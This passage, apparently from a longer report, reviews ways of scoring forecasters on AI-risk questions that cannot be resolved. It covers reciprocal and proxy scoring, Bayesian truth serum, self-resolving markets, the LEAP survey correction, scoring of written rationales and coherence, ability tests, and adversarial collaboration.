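The last term rewards forecasters for sharing a mistake. Suppose the right answer for some risk is 10%, but the whole reference group has read the same reassuring papers and says 2%. Someone who also says 2% gets a perfect peer score, while someone who says 10% is penalized.

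Peer scoring also changes forecasters' incentives. The Brier score rewards them for stating what they believe, while a squared penalty against another group's forecast rewards them for predicting that forecast. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, illustrates the difference with a game in which two players label a picture and win if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the partner probably won't know the species. Decision makers consult experts for this kind of uncommon knowledge, but rewarding simple agreement gives experts a reason to leave it out.

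### Two teams that predict each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) try to solve this problem by choosing the peers carefully. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and splits them into two teams that can't talk to each other. Each forecaster's prize depends on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. If they all know that the other team is also very good, each forecaster's best guess of that team's median should be close to their best guess of the true answer.

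The paper shows what can go wrong with three imaginary forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. If all three do the modelling and say 500 million, nobody gains by switching. The same is true if all three say 0, because anyone who did the modelling and said 500 million would lose the prize. Economists call each of these outcomes an equilibrium, and the scoring rule gives the accurate one no advantage.

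Karger and colleagues use three assumptions to rule out outcomes in which forecasters skip the modelling. First, Anna always does the modelling, and the prize is large enough to make it worthwhile. Second, Bob and Charlie know that someone in the tournament always does it, but not necessarily who. Third, anyone who does the modelling expects everyone else who does it to reach the same answer. Under these assumptions, only an answer of 500 million can win, so Bob and Charlie do the modelling too.

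Anna has this power because the prize requires all three answers to match. The version for real tournaments scores people against the other team's median, and one diligent member of a team of 12 can't move the median if the other 11 say 0. About half the team would have to be as diligent as Anna, so the method depends heavily on recruiting people who would work hard anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that good forecasters who expect weak ones to give a poor answer will give it too.

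For AI risk, the least plausible assumption is that forecasters who work hard will all reach the same answer. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely after months of argument.

Forecasters may also care about being right, regardless of the prize. In the paper's more general model, a forecaster's best answer is a weighted average of their own estimate and what they expect others to say. Suppose Ben thinks a risk is 10%, expects the others to say 2%, and cares equally about being right and the prize. Ben should report 6%. The model avoids this distortion by assuming that everyone's information is unbiased, so Ben has no reason to expect lower answers from the others.

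The paper proposes large teams to deal with uncommon knowledge. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But whoever finds it also has to persuade enough teammates to move the median. To discourage collusion, the paper recommends anonymous team membership and more than two teams.

### A test on questions that resolved within a month

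In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants ten questions about the last day of that month, on subjects such as COVID-19 vaccinations, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned each to one of three groups. The first group competed for $100 prizes based on accuracy, measured by squared error, which the paper calls Brier scoring. The second competed for the same prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters. The third, a control group, was told that the prizes would go to people drawn at random.

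The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's average, so a more negative number is better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very inaccurate forecasts raised its average error. The first measure uses only the participants' middle estimates, and the second uses all five percentiles they gave, from the 5th to the 95th.

| Group | People | Middle estimates | All five percentiles |
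|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as rewarding accuracy directly on middle estimates, and both clearly beat the control group. On the full set of percentiles, reciprocal scoring improved on the control group by only about two-thirds as much as rewarding accuracy directly did, a statistically significant shortfall (p = 0.03). This is a little worrying because the full set includes the less likely outcomes, which matter most for catastrophes. Participants in the two scored groups spent about the same time on the survey and consulted similar numbers of sources.

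Lehmann notes that the participants in the experiment were trying to match superforecasters, who were themselves competing to be accurate about real events. The results therefore show that people work about as hard to match a panel of experts as to match reality, but the experiment didn't test what happens when two teams are only predicting each other's answers.

Success on these questions is also little evidence of success on distant ones, because a month ahead the superforecasters' median was bound to be a good substitute for the truth. Everyone could look up the current oil price and the latest vaccination figures, and the superforecasters had long records on similar questions. Questions about 2100 have neither comparable data nor a comparable record, so a participant could predict the panel's answer just as well and earn the same reward even if the panel was badly wrong.

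### A test on policies nobody could check

The second study used two separate teams. In August 2020, about two dozen forecasters with excellent records estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. An ordinary conditional question would have been misleading because governments are more likely to require masks when a pandemic is severe, so someone who thinks masks save lives could still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one. Asking about a policy adopted immediately, with everything else unchanged, avoids this problem, but nobody can ever observe the answer.

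The two teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected the largest benefit, more than 40,000 lives saved, from a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, on average by about 15%.

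But the forecasters were far too optimistic about the pandemic itself. Their combined median was 280,000 deaths for 2020, and the actual figure was about 379,000. Their error was larger for 2021, the more distant year. They predicted 110,000 deaths, and 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The teams made these errors even though they agreed with one another. They couldn't communicate, but they drew on the same kinds of published models and news reports.

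Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It was less favourable to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Astral Codex Ten found the overall order reasonable, but said a closer match would not have been very impressive because forecasters could have copied the best available study. There is no comparable study of AI catastrophe that forecasters could copy or that their answers could be checked against.

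### Other ways to score without an outcome

Proxy scoring is the simplest method related to reciprocal scoring. It scores each person on how close their forecast is to a combined forecast, such as the average of everyone's answers, without dividing people into teams. Lehmann reports an experiment by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues in which proxy scoring and the Brier score improved forecasts of unlikely events by about the same amount, compared with no reward for accuracy. In an earlier study of Australian film revenues, people rewarded for being close to the median forecast beat random guessing. They did much better on other questions where the reward depended on the actual revenue, though those questions may have been easier.

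Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for the share of others who will give each answer. It rewards accurate predictions of the shares, and it also rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

bonus for an answer = ln(actual share / predicted share)

If 30% of a panel answers yes when everyone predicted 20%, each yes earns a bonus of ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, and each no loses 0.13. The reasoning is that people should treat their own opinion as slight evidence of what others think, and so expect it to be more common than the rest of the panel predicts. If they do, answering honestly gives them the best expected bonus. According to Karger and colleagues, a 2017 study found that the method made people more honest in online surveys, though that is different from making them better forecasters.

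Prelec and two colleagues later used the same comparison to choose an answer instead of rewarding people. Their "surprisingly popular" rule picks whichever answer is more common than the panel predicted, even if most people reject it. For example, many people wrongly believe Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it's Harrisburg also know others will get it wrong, so the correct answer is more popular than the panel predicted. Over several hundred questions, on subjects from state capitals to skin lesions, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. It works when a minority knows something the majority doesn't suspect. That condition may not hold for AI risk, because the two camps have heard each other's arguments and each thinks it is the informed one.

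Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have forecasters answer one at a time, each after seeing all the earlier forecasts. After every forecast there is a fixed chance that the market closes. With a 5% chance, it closes after 20 forecasts on average. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome, and everyone except the last few people, who get a flat fee, is paid for improving on the forecast before theirs. If the previous forecast was p, the new one is q and the final one is r, the payment is proportional to

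r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Someone who raises a forecast from 10% to 20% gains 0.13 if the market ends at 30% and loses 0.04 if it ends back at 10%.

The final forecaster has seen more than anyone else, so their answer should be the best available. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if all forecasters share the same prior beliefs and their information is independent given the true answer. AI experts seem to start from very different beliefs, and many have read the same papers. A long sequence of forecasts could then contain much less information than its length suggests.

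These methods give the organiser different things:

| Method | Reference for the score | Usable as individual weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | Another team's median | Yes |
| Proxy scoring | The combined forecast | Yes |
| Bayesian truth serum | Actual and predicted shares | Yes, over many questions |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Actual and predicted shares | No, only an answer |
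| Self-resolving market | The last forecast | No, mainly a final forecast |

A self-resolving market pays individuals, but the payments are a poor basis for weighting their opinions, because each person answers only once and someone who happens to answer after a bad forecast has more room to improve on it.

There is some evidence that peer scores can identify good forecasters. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used peer scores to weight people with no track record, and the combined forecasts were more accurate than those from various existing methods across 14 sets of human forecasts. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes peer scores as almost as good as actual results for evaluating forecasters. This is the most direct support for using peer scores as weights, but it comes from questions whose answers became known.

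After reviewing more than 25 methods, Lehmann concludes that the evidence for them is sparse and weak, and doesn't yet recommend any for use in policy. The main problem is that most are too complicated for participants to understand, and a reward can't encourage honesty if people don't see how their answers affect it.

### What peer scores showed in the 2022 tournament

For questions about dates after 2030, the tournament's participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, so nobody had to present a prediction of other people's views as their own opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, including AI.

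Hadshar compares the median estimates of everyone in each group with those of the group's best fifth at predicting others:

| Event caused by AI by 2100 | All superforecasters | Best fifth | All AI experts | Best fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

Using peer scores as weights would sharply lower the estimated risk of extinction. If AI experts and superforecasters count equally, the average probability is 1.7% for all participants but 0.16% for the best peer predictors. The two groups would also disagree less, with the experts' estimate less than three times the superforecasters' instead of eight times. But the best fifth of the AI experts was only five people, so replacing one or two of them could have changed their median a great deal.

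In their journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. These participants also made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no outcome will soon prove them wrong.

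This could be a sign of poor judgement. What other participants think is a matter of fact, and these people had months to learn it from discussions. Someone who still overestimates how worried the others are may not have listened closely, or may overrate how persuasive the arguments are. Either habit could also distort a forecast about AI.

Holding a minority view would produce the same pattern, though, even in people whose judgement is no worse than anyone else's. Suppose everyone's guess about the group median is off by a tenth of the distance towards their own view. If the median is 2%, a worried person at 20% guesses 3.8% and is wrong by 1.8 percentage points, while a sceptic at 1% guesses 1.9% and is wrong by 0.1. If the median were 19%, the sceptic would be wrong by 1.8 points and the worried person by 0.1. Peer scoring would then favour the worried camp, even though neither anyone's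 reasoning nor the risk from AI had changed.

The superforecasters' advantage also has a social explanation. Hadshar reports that they scored better than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Their predictions of the experts' answers count in their favour, but the experts came from several fields, so an AI researcher may have known little about what a specialist in nuclear weapons would say.

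The questions that have resolved don't support using these scores to weight forecasts of AI risk. Participants' peer scores were clearly related to their risk estimates, but their short-term accuracy was not. The superforecasters had better peer scores than the experts but underestimated AI progress by more, though this comparison is based on only four closely related results.

In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues call peer scores a "silver standard" and advise treating them warily. They recommend pairing every long-range question with a peer question, so that researchers can eventually compare the two kinds of accuracy. They would trust a peer score only where it demonstrably reduces noise or bias, or helps to predict real outcomes. By that test, the tournament's peer scores should not yet be used to weight estimates for 2100.

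An organiser could separate judgement from popularity more directly by comparing people who hold equally unusual views. If, among participants who put the risk near 20%, those who better predicted their peers' answers also did better on resolved AI questions, their peer-prediction scores would reflect more than their distance from the majority. There were too few such participants and too few resolved questions in 2022 for this comparison to be very informative, but a larger panel could make it.

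### When a panel's vote becomes the answer

A related problem arose in the institute's LEAP survey, which used future opinions to settle a question. The survey asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of its scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The institute's report originally presented this as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would be the best match.

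In November 2025 Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a share of votes isn't a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The pseudonymous blogger titotal then worked out how far apart the two numbers could be. Take a forecaster who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress really is rapid, and 20% of the time if it isn't. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is

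0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

So her honest answer about the panel is 36%, much higher than her own estimate of 23%. There would be a gap even if she thought the panel wasn't biased towards rapid progress. If she gave it a 10% chance of being wrong in either direction, her answer would still be 28%.

The survey actually asked for the share of panellists who would choose "rapid", not the chance that the panel as a whole would pick it. If the forecaster expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" in one case and 20% in the other, the probability-weighted average is again 36%. That is her best answer if the organiser penalises squared errors, as LEAP does. If the penalty were proportional to the size of the error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she thinks more likely. Few people would work this out during a long survey.

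We can infer little from the published figure about what the forecasters believed. With the same expectations about the panel, someone who answered 23% would personally give rapid progress only about a 4% chance, whereas someone who trusted the panel completely and gave the same answer would give it a 23% chance. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he had misread the question, so some of the answers probably were the forecasters' own probabilities.

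The institute's researchers chose a vote because informed people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives the organiser something to score. A co-author of the report defended the design as a form of "intersubjective resolution", citing proxy scoring and reciprocal scoring as precedents. Ezra Karger added that some experts are stubborn. Even if Bob will call progress rapid whatever happens, his prediction of what his peers will say is still useful, and the organiser can reward him for getting it right. titotal accepted that such questions are worth asking but replied that a single number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel.

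By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error didn't greatly affect the report's main findings, which rest on many other questions, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate them.

The suggested fix is to ask experts first for their own probability of each scenario, and then how the panel will vote. LEAP could publish the first answer as the expert's opinion and score the second in 2030. An expert who answered 23% and then 36% would also reveal some doubt about the panel's judgement.

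## Can the quality of reasoning stand in for a track record?

Peer scores penalise a forecaster for holding an unusual view, even a correct one. An organiser can instead judge the quality of the explanation behind a forecast. This works for people with no record and on questions that will never resolve. Forecasters who explain themselves well tend to be more accurate on ordinary questions. But the link is too weak to justify large differences in weight, and on AI risk the two camps disagree about what good reasoning looks like.

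### Signs of skill

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews more than 40 measures that might identify good forecasters and sorts them into five families. Accuracy measures compare forecasts with outcomes, and are the only ones that need questions that have resolved. Peer-based measures compare forecasts with other people's. Behavioural measures record what people do while forecasting, such as how often they change their forecasts and what they write to explain them. Dispositional measures come from tests of intelligence, thinking style and personality. Expertise measures include knowledge tests, qualifications and people's ratings of their own expertise.

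They then tested measures from each family on 515 members of the Good Judgment Project who had worked alone. When a measure came from the forecasts themselves, they calculated it on half of each person's questions and checked it against accuracy on the other half. The table gives some of the correlations, with positive numbers meaning better accuracy. The last column converts each correlation r into the chance that, of two random forecasters, the one who looks better on the measure is more accurate. If the measure and accuracy both follow bell curves, that chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

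| Measure | Family | Correlation with accuracy | Picks the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | Accuracy | 0.74 | 77% |
| Closeness to the group's forecast | Peer-based | 0.60 | 70% |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | Behavioural | 0.45 | 65% |
| Changing forecasts often | Behavioural | 0.32 | 60% |
| Intelligence tests | Dispositional | 0.27 | 59% |
| Political knowledge test | Expertise | 0.10 | 53% |
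| Advanced degree | Expertise | −0.01 | 50% |
| Self-rated expertise | Expertise | 0.00 | 50% |

The signs that committees usually use to choose advisers rank lowest as predictors of forecasting skill. In one older study of political experts, reviewed by Atanasov and Himmelstein, the more famous experts were also more overconfident. But this evidence comes mostly from questions about world politics that lasted about three months. Specialists had an advantage in the 25-year forecasts of nuclear proliferation, so an organiser shouldn't conclude that knowing about AI is useless for forecasting it.

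Atanasov and Himmelstein expected peer-based measures to help most in a tournament on existential risk, followed by behavioural ones, with intelligence and knowledge tests moderately useful. They based this prediction on data from short-range questions. They couldn't include rationales in their own comparison because forecasters working alone had little reason to write detailed ones.

### What good explanations have in common

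Human raters can score an explanation using a long-established rubric for integrative complexity, which is how well a writer recognises different perspectives and connects them. The rubric has seven levels. At level 1, the writer sees only one side. At level 3 the writer develops at least two perspectives, at level 5 connects them explicitly, and at level 7 explains how they interact or trade off. Software can now estimate the level from the text and distinguish dialectical complexity (weighing considerations that pull in opposite directions) from elaborative complexity (giving several reasons for the same conclusion).

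In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022), Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues applied this software to two sets of geopolitical forecasts. They also looked for comparison classes in the forecasters' explanations. These are groups of similar past cases that show how often something happens (its base rate). One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. Only the second explanation gives a starting point for a base rate. The researchers trained a program to detect comparison classes using 200 explanations, half of which contained one. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with human ratings.

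The first set of forecasts came from 485 paid participants in a 2019 tournament, whose explanations averaged 73 words. The second came from four years of the Good Judgment Project. This table shows how features of people's explanations correlated with their accuracy, with some of the project's figures taken from Atanasov and Himmelstein's review:

| Feature of the explanation | 2019 tournament | Good Judgment Project |
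|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Elaborative complexity | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Length | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Words about the future | −0.09 | −0.21 |

If a reasoning score has a correlation of 0.18 with accuracy, choosing the higher-scoring of two forecasters picks the better one 56% of the time. At 0.32, it does so 60% of the time. Length accounts for part of even this small advantage. In the 2019 data, the scores for comparison classes and complexity had correlations above 0.7 with the number of words, although comparison classes and dialectical complexity predicted accuracy better than length alone. The higher figures for the Good Judgment Project may also partly reflect its training, which taught people to use comparison classes and improved their accuracy in other ways.

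People's written explanations are a better guide to their accuracy than their own reports of how they reason. In the project's fourth year, forecasters ticked a box if they had used a comparison class. Their answers had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the program's analysis of their explanations.

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate of 2,284 people on a public forecasting site. The best forecasters wrote longer explanations than the worst, averaging about 69 words compared with 47. They also expressed more uncertainty, wrote more about the past, quoted outside sources more often and used less emotional language. A computer model using only the text classified people into the correct group about 70% of the time.

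A harder test used only the first explanation each person had written. From these, a language model picked the 100 people it rated most skilled, and 67 of them were in the more accurate half. Picking the 100 people with the best Brier scores on their first forecast found 62, and chance would have found 50. One explanation therefore identified accurate forecasters at least as well as one known outcome did, but it takes dozens of outcomes to measure anyone's skill.

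Some of these signs of skill depend on the setting. When Zong and colleagues turned to financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings, they found that the more accurate forecasts contained fewer uncertain statements, so a rubric that gave credit for hedging would have favored the less accurate ones. They suggest that good forecasters are more cautious overall, but that any one person is more often right when unusually sure. They had only 19 analysts, too few to test this properly.

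The traits associated with accuracy also depend on how researchers score it. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Individual foresight* that errors should count for more as a question nears its end, because forecasters have better information by then. They rescored 9,694 forecasters on 498 geopolitical questions this way and found that accuracy went with different traits than under the ordinary Brier score. On their measure, training and teamwork may not improve forecasters' accuracy.

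### Weighting by reasons and quizzes

A feature can predict accuracy and still be of little use for weighting. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues tested this in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (2021), using data from repliCATS, a project in which people estimate whether published social science findings would hold up if someone repeated the study. At a two-day workshop in 2019, 25 participants, mostly postgraduate students or early-career researchers, assessed 25 findings that other researchers had already tried to replicate. They discussed each finding, gave a final probability and wrote down their reasons.

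Coders then counted the distinct reasons each person gave, and the researchers gave more weight to people with more reasons. In a simplified version, if Ana gives four reasons for 80% and Ben gives one reason for 40%, the combined forecast is (4 × 80% + 1 × 40%) / 5 = 72%, compared with 60% under equal weighting. A second weighting rule also gave credit for using different kinds of reasons across findings. A third weighted people by their scores on an optional quiz on statistics and research methods.

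The Brier scores of the 21 rules ranged only from 0.11 to 0.15, so no rule can have beaten the simple average by more than about 0.04. The simple average was among the weaker rules, but the two rules based on reasons also had poor Brier scores compared with the rest, so any gain from counting reasons must have been small. On two sets of geopolitical forecasts, where the researchers could test fewer rules, the best and worst rules differed by 0.01 in one and 0.02 in the other.

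The participants who gave more reasons were more accurate on average, and those with better quiz scores were slightly more accurate. But averaging 25 people's answers already cancels out many individual errors, so a weak signal can improve the result only a little. The researchers also suspect that people explained some of their reasons aloud and didn't bother to type them.

The method that performed most consistently weighted everyone equally, then pushed the average towards 0% or 100%, turning 70% into about 94%. The researchers set the size of the push using the known outcomes, which nobody can do for AI catastrophe. Hanea and colleagues doubt that their results justify the extra work of giving participants a quiz.

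### Probabilities that contradict each other

Logical consistency is easier to judge than the quality of an argument. Suppose Ana gives a 50% chance that AI will outperform people at everything by 2100 and, if that happens, a 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction by then. She thinks weaker AI couldn't cause extinction. Her overall probability of extinction from AI by 2100 should therefore be 50% × 20% = 10%, but when asked for it separately, she says 3%.

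One way to measure the contradiction is to find the closest set of answers that obeys the rules of probability. For Ana, that set is about 49%, 17.3% and 8.5%. Squaring the three changes, adding them up and taking the square root gives a distance of 6.2 percentage points. Coherence weighting gives more influence to people whose answers need less correction.

There is decent evidence that consistent forecasters are more accurate. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite a study in which people's consistency errors correlated with their factual errors at 0.68. In another, an 18-item consistency test correlated at 0.50 with accuracy on 11 forecasting questions, and a 9-item version correlated at 0.39. A third study included questions with no correct answer, and people who skipped them were more accurate on the rest (a correlation of 0.46). These correlations are stronger than any for written explanations,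 though 11 questions is a short test of accuracy.

Consistency can't show which camp is right about AI, because a sceptic who answers 50%, 0.2% and 0.1% and a worried forecaster who answers 50%, 40% and 20% are both consistent. Measuring the distance in percentage points also favours people who give low probabilities. Suppose Ben answers 50% and 0.2% but puts the overall risk at 1%. That is ten times what his other answers imply, while Ana's 3% is off by a factor of about three. Yet Ben's distance is only 0.8 points, so he would get much more weight than Ana. An organiser could avoid this by measuring ratios instead.

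It may be more useful to show Ana the contradiction and ask which number she wants to change. She might raise the overall risk to 10%, or she might decide that the chance of extinction from very powerful AI is 6% rather than 20%. A decision maker would learn more about her view from either answer than from giving her opinion less weight.

Researchers already use consistency to check AI systems' long-range forecasts. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on about 50,000 questions generated from news stories. The training made the model more accurate on new questions about the following months and made its long-range forecasts much more consistent. Practice on short-range questions can therefore improve the consistency of long-range forecasts, but this result doesn't show that it improves their accuracy.

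### Tests of ability

An organiser can also test people before they forecast anything. Himmelstein and colleagues found that intelligence tests taken beforehand consistently predicted accuracy. In the studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, scores on most single tests correlated with accuracy at about 0.15 to 0.3. These tests included completing a series of numbers and solving problems whose obvious answer is wrong. Free tests predicted accuracy as well as a set that included commercial ones.

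Questionnaires about thinking style are worse predictors of accuracy. In an early study of political experts, Philip Tetlock found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who see the world through one big idea. But when members of the Good Judgment Project rated themselves on a similar scale, the correlation with accuracy was only 0.08 and could easily have been due to chance. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that once a questionnaire becomes well known, people learn which answers make them look good.

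The most ambitious test is the one-hour Forecasting Proficiency Test. Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, who developed it, report that it explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy (a correlation of about 0.87). But it includes some real forecasting questions, which take a month or more to resolve. In an early version, the cognitive tasks alone explained about 40% (a correlation of 0.63). These tasks include extending patterns, revising a probability given new evidence, and recognizing that 9 in 100 is a smaller chance than 1 in 10, despite the larger numbers. That early version was better at identifying poor forecasters than the very best ones.

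This makes the test a sensible way to screen a large panel. Someone who can't tell which of two small probabilities is larger shouldn't have much influence on an estimate of extinction risk. The test would be less useful for choosing between AI experts and superforecasters, since most of them would probably do well. Atanasov and Himmelstein illustrate this with an imaginary tournament that admits only people with an IQ above 140, where differences in IQ would predict very little.

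The test can save an organiser the months it takes to build a track record, but neither the test nor a record shows whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to forecasts for 2100.

### Who judges the judges?

Once forecasters know what raters are looking for, they can supply it without forecasting any better. In an experiment in its fourth year, the Good Judgment Project judged some forecasters on how well their explanations followed its guidelines, which included using comparison classes, instead of on their accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues report that these forecasters wrote explanations more than a third longer than those of other trained forecasters. Their accuracy was about the same. For people working alone, it was 0.00 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.01 for the other trained forecasters, and for teams it was 0.18 compared with 0.21. In a statistical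 model covering all four years, this kind of judging had a small estimated benefit of 0.04, less than half that of training. AI models make the problem worse, because anyone can now ask one for a fluent explanation that cites base rates and considers both sides.

Raters may also have little written reasoning to judge. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* points out that few people can spend ten hours on each question when a tournament has more than 30. An explanation may therefore be short mainly because the forecaster lacked time. A panel on AI risk could ask fewer questions and leave more time for each, since it wouldn't be using the answers to measure accuracy.

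Even experts who have time to think may disagree about which research proposals are better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements the researchers felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that a human expert would agree with the preferred answer on these pairs 77% of the time. Agreement would presumably have been lower without the discussion and the filter.

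The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so this is barely distinguishable from chance. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance to think. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, by the reader's estimate, and the model wrote little and couldn't search the web. More effort might raise both figures.

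The test's correct answers are also only the researchers' preferences, because nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which ones work. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from papers submitted to a conference. It labels them by the conference reviewers' soundness scores, so an AI model that shared the reviewers' prejudices would do well on this test too.

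Forecasts allow a better test because many of them do resolve. An organiser could give AI models and human raters old explanations with the probabilities removed, ask them which forecaster was more accurate, and check their answers against the record. The test would need questions that resolved after the models' training ended. Judges that passed would deserve a little more trust on similar questions that haven't resolved. Zong and colleagues' experiment with first explanations was an early version of this test, but it used ordinary geopolitical questions.

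### When the rubric takes a side

Judging the quality of reasoning is also harder for AI risk because the two camps disagree about how far to trust long theoretical arguments. Suppose Ben writes, "People have often predicted that a new technology would destroy humanity, and none has." Ana writes, "Companies will build systems that are more capable than people, and people will lose control of them." Under the scoring that worked for geopolitical questions, Ben gets credit for using a comparison class and focusing on the past, while Ana loses marks for having no comparison class and for writing about the future.

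Ana could improve her score by writing that more capable species have often driven less capable ones to extinction. Both explanations would then contain a comparison class, but a program that counts comparison classes can't determine which one is more relevant to AI, and that is a large part of what the camps disagree about. Karvetski and colleagues warn that a crude comparison class can group cases that don't belong together.

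The evidence for base rates comes mostly from questions about events such as elections and missile launches, which have many similar cases to count. In the 2022 tournament, predicting no change worked well on most questions but failed on AI progress. This means nobody has tested whether people who rely on base rates are more accurate about events without precedent, so a rubric that favours such people assumes part of the answer. None of this shows that Ana's argument is right.

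Dialectical complexity is a fairer standard, since people in either camp can set out the other side's best argument and explain why it doesn't persuade them. But people who write this way tend to hold less extreme views, so the standard isn't perfectly neutral. It would probably count against people who put the chance of catastrophe at 99% or at zero.

An organiser who uses rationale scores could limit the damage by comparing people only with others in their own camp. If the worried and sceptical camps each keep half the total weight, the scores can affect who has most influence within each camp but can't shift weight between camps. The organiser could also check the scores by having raters from both camps score every explanation. If sceptical raters give sceptics an average of 5 out of 7 and worried forecasters 3, while worried raters do the reverse, the scores mostly reflect which side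 the rater is on.

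## What does adversarial collaboration yield when neither side gives way?

People who disagree about AI risk may never agree on whose reasoning is better, but they can work together to find out what would settle the argument. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a test that both accept and write down in advance how each result would change their views. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the method and was recommending it by 2003. The main attempt to use it on AI risk, in 2023, left the two sides nearly as far apart as before. It did produce a list of events that the participants said would change their minds, and a few of those have now happened or come close.

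### How often opponents change their minds

In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe adversarial collaboration as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. Each side first has to describe the other's position fairly. The two sides then agree on what to measure and which results would count against whom, before anyone collects data. People who have used the method recommend a neutral arbiter to settle disputes about the design, and a public record of the methods so that nobody can reinterpret them afterwards.

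The tests in adversarial collaborations are seldom decisive. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said, in effect, "it's complicated". None thought the results had favoured the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their views enough. Isch and colleagues know of no project in which one side openly admitted thorough defeat.

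More often, each side turns out to be right under some conditions. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two US studies with 6,181 participants. They tested whether people on the right are slower to change their beliefs in response to evidence, whether people at both political extremes are, or whether left and right are much the same. According to the paper's subtitle, the answer depends on the question.

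Even the 34% figure probably makes the method look better than it is, because all 29 scholars came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, and nobody who had given up on a collaboration replied. Still, most rated the joint work above their other research, and 27 said they would do it again.

### The 2023 collaboration on AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, after its 2022 tournament had failed to bring the views of experts and superforecasters closer together. The project's 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all estimated in that tournament that AI had less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their written reasoning.

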